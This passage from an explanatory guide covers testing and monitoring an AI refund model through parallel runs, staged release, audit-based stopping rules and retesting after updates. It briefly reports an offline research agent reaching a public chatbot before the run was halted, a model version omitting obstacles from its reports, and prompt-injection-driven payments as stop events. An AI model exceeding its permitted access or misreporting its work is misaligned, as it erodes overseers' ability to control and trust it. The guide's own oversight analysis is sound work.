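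Suppose clerks get 300 of 10,000 requests wrong, the model gets 200 wrong, and the clerks' mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If every decision is either to pay or to refuse, the clerk and the model will both be wrong on about 6 requests and will disagree on about 488. Two experts who each spend five minutes on every disagreement will need about 81 hours in total. They would find the clerk wrong in about 294 cases and the model wrong in about 194, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

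But if the clerks and the model find the same requests confusing, they could both be wrong on the same 100 requests. They would then disagree on only 300, and experts who reviewed only those would find half of the model's errors. The experts also need to decide a random sample of the requests on which the clerk and the model agreed.

A parallel run provides no evidence about the catch rate, because no clerk is reviewing the model's proposals. It also can't show how fraudsters will respond once their messages can influence a payment, or whether customers will complain about the model's decisions. A run in October won't include January's gift cards. The retailer also saves nothing during the run, since staff still do all the work.

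### Releasing in stages

After the parallel run, the retailer can let the model handle a small share of live requests. The retailer should choose them at random. If managers pick only easy requests, or only those written in English, the results won't apply to the rest.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Past requests | Errors on familiar kinds of case | Problems with new products or live data |
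| Parallel run | Errors on current cases, compared with staff | How clerks and fraudsters react to the model |
| 5% of live requests, all rechecked by experts | How the clerk uses the proposals, and what customers complain about | Rare failures, and the effect of a full workload |
| All requests, with a monthly audit | Fatigue, changes over the seasons and new kinds of fraud | Failures too rare for the audit to find |

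At 5%, the model handles 500 requests a month. If its error rate is still 2%, it makes about 10 errors, and a clerk who catches 80% lets 2 through. Experts can correct those before the customer loses anything. But a clerk who stops 8 of 10 errors could have a true catch rate from 49% to 94%, so the retailer still needs seeded errors to measure that rate. A failure that affects one request in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing in 500 requests.

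A clerk with 500 proposals a month is also less tired than one with 10,000, and a fraudster has little reason to study a system that handles one request in twenty. A good result at 5% is therefore a reason to try 20%, not 100%. The retailer should write down the results it requires before each increase. Customers seldom complain about being paid too much, so a month without complaints is weak evidence for expanding the trial.

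A parallel run followed by a small release answers much of the objection that people discover a system's limits only by using it. The parallel run tests the model on new cases without risk to customers. The small release adds real reviewers and real consequences, with few enough cases that experts can recheck them all. Some limits will still appear only at full volume, so the retailer has to keep auditing.

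Companies' published accounts of using agents don't always include the figures that another company would need. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how three companies use Claude Code with the automated check that approves or blocks its actions. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, lets agents work overnight on tasks with a measurable goal, but reviews their comments on colleagues' code before they are posted. At Gusto, a technology company for small businesses, an engineer checks each action by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, has set the check not to approve messages from Claude to other people.

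These are sensible ways to narrow a function according to how serious a mistake would be. But Anthropic published the account to promote its product, and the account contains no error rates. Gusto found that the check had blocked something in roughly 10% of sessions, which the account presents as evidence that the check was working. Readers can't tell whether 10% is good without knowing how many of those blocks were correct and how many harmful actions the check allowed. The Swedish trial of breast cancer screening described earlier is a better model for a deployer's report because it randomly assigned women to the old or new arrangement and counted the results in both groups.

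### A stopping rule

Once the model handles every request, experts audit 500 proposals a month, chosen at random from those the clerk approved. They decide each case without seeing the model's proposal. The sample must include refusals as well as payments, or the audit would miss every wrongful refusal. If the experts find four or more errors, the retailer stops using the model. The retailer also needs to check the proposals the clerk rejected separately, since some of those were correct.

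If a share p of approved proposals is wrong, the chance that an audit triggers a stop is

1 − Σ C(500, k) × p<sup>k</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>500−k</sup>, for k from 0 to 3

where C(500, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from 500. The table applies this to a model that gets 2% of its proposals wrong:

| Clerk's catch rate | Share of approved proposals that are wrong | Chance of a stop each month | Average wait for a stop |
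|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2%, the accepted rate | 2% | 53 months |
| 80% | 0.4% | 14% | 7 months |
| 50% | 1% | 74% | 1.4 months |
| 15% | 1.7% | 97% | 1 month |

A limit of four errors is a compromise. With a limit of three, a function running at the accepted rate would be stopped in 8% of months, or about once a year. A limit of five would almost eliminate these false alarms, but the audit would miss the 1.7% rate in about 7% of months, compared with 3% for a limit of four.

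Even with a limit of four, there is about a 20% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The rule is also slow to detect small changes. If the share of wrong decisions doubles to 0.4%, the retailer will make about 140 extra errors on average before the rule triggers a stop. The rule detects large increases faster, which is when delay does most harm. At 1.7%, the retailer makes 150 extra errors in a single month.

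The retailer could add up the results of twelve audits to detect a doubling of the error rate with fewer false alarms. At the accepted rate, it would expect 12 errors in 6,000 cases. A limit of 19 would give a false alarm in about 4% of years and detect a doubling that lasted all year about 87% of the time.

An audit that finds no errors doesn't prove that the function is within its limit. If all 500 audited decisions are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.6%. The retailer would need three months in a row with no errors found to show that the rate was no higher than 0.2%.

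Some events should stop the function the first time they happen, such as the model revealing a customer's address or a planted instruction causing a payment. The retailer should then investigate, and hold any refunds that the clerk has approved but the bank hasn't yet paid.

Somebody must have the authority to act on an alarm at once. Mint reports that on 20 September an OpenAI research agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot during training. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run didn't stop until about two and a half hours later. In that time, a refund function that runs around the clock would process about 35 requests, and an agent that can delete files could do far more harm.

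Stopping also requires staff. Deciding all 10,000 requests without the model takes about eight clerks at five minutes per request, while reviewing the model's proposals at one minute each takes fewer than two. A retailer that has let the other six go can't stop using the model, even if its rule requires it to. To avoid this, a retailer could keep trained people in other departments, or plan a partial stop in which staff take back only the kinds of request on which the model is failing.

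The function should restart only after the retailer has found the cause and tested the repair. A good audit the following month isn't enough, because even at an error rate of 0.4%, twice the limit, an audit has an 86% chance of finding fewer than four errors.

### What makes earlier evidence lapse

Test results apply only to the model, instructions, tools and mix of cases that were tested. Zhao cites 2023 research by Chen and colleagues, which found that versions of ChatGPT assessed only months apart behaved substantially differently. A company that had tested the earlier version could not have relied on those results for the later one.

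GPT-6.2 Astra is a recent example. Besides leaving obstacles out of its reports more often, it initially resisted jailbreaks less well, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests it refuses. Suppose the refund model used to note when it couldn't open a customer's photograph, and a new version doesn't. It might get just as many proposals right, but the clerk would lose a warning and catch fewer of the wrong ones. The retailer would have to retest the clerk as well as the model.

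Different changes affect different parts of the file:

- A new model version or new instructions can change anything, so all the tests need repeating.
- A new tool or permission mainly calls for another attack test, plus a check that the model still does its ordinary work.
- A new group of customers changes the mix of requests. If the retailer has already tested those kinds of request, it can recalculate the error rate, but if they write in Polish it needs new cases.
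- A new marking guide or a new judge can change the measured error rate even if the model is exactly the same.

Developers also retest their own updates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) accompanied an October update of two models and covers subjects including prompt injection, invented facts and compliance with restrictions. A deployer can learn from such a report what may have changed, but none of its tests used this retailer's refund requests.

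Repeating every test after each small update would be expensive, and Zhao suggests light monitoring between full tests. The retailer can also save time by comparing the new version's answers with the old version's. Suppose experts have already judged the old version on 1,000 requests and found 20 errors, and the new version answers 30 of those requests differently. Experts need to judge only those 30 new answers, which takes two people about 5 hours in total instead of 167. If the new version corrects 6 old errors and makes 24 new ones, it gets 38 of the 1,000 wrong, and the retailer should keep the old version for as long as it is available.

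Even if the new version does better, the retailer needs a fresh sample before relying on it, because staff may have used the old 1,000 requests to adjust the instructions, and customers' requests may have changed since the retailer collected that sample. The retailer then gives the file a new version number and expiry date, and puts the new version through its own parallel run and small release.
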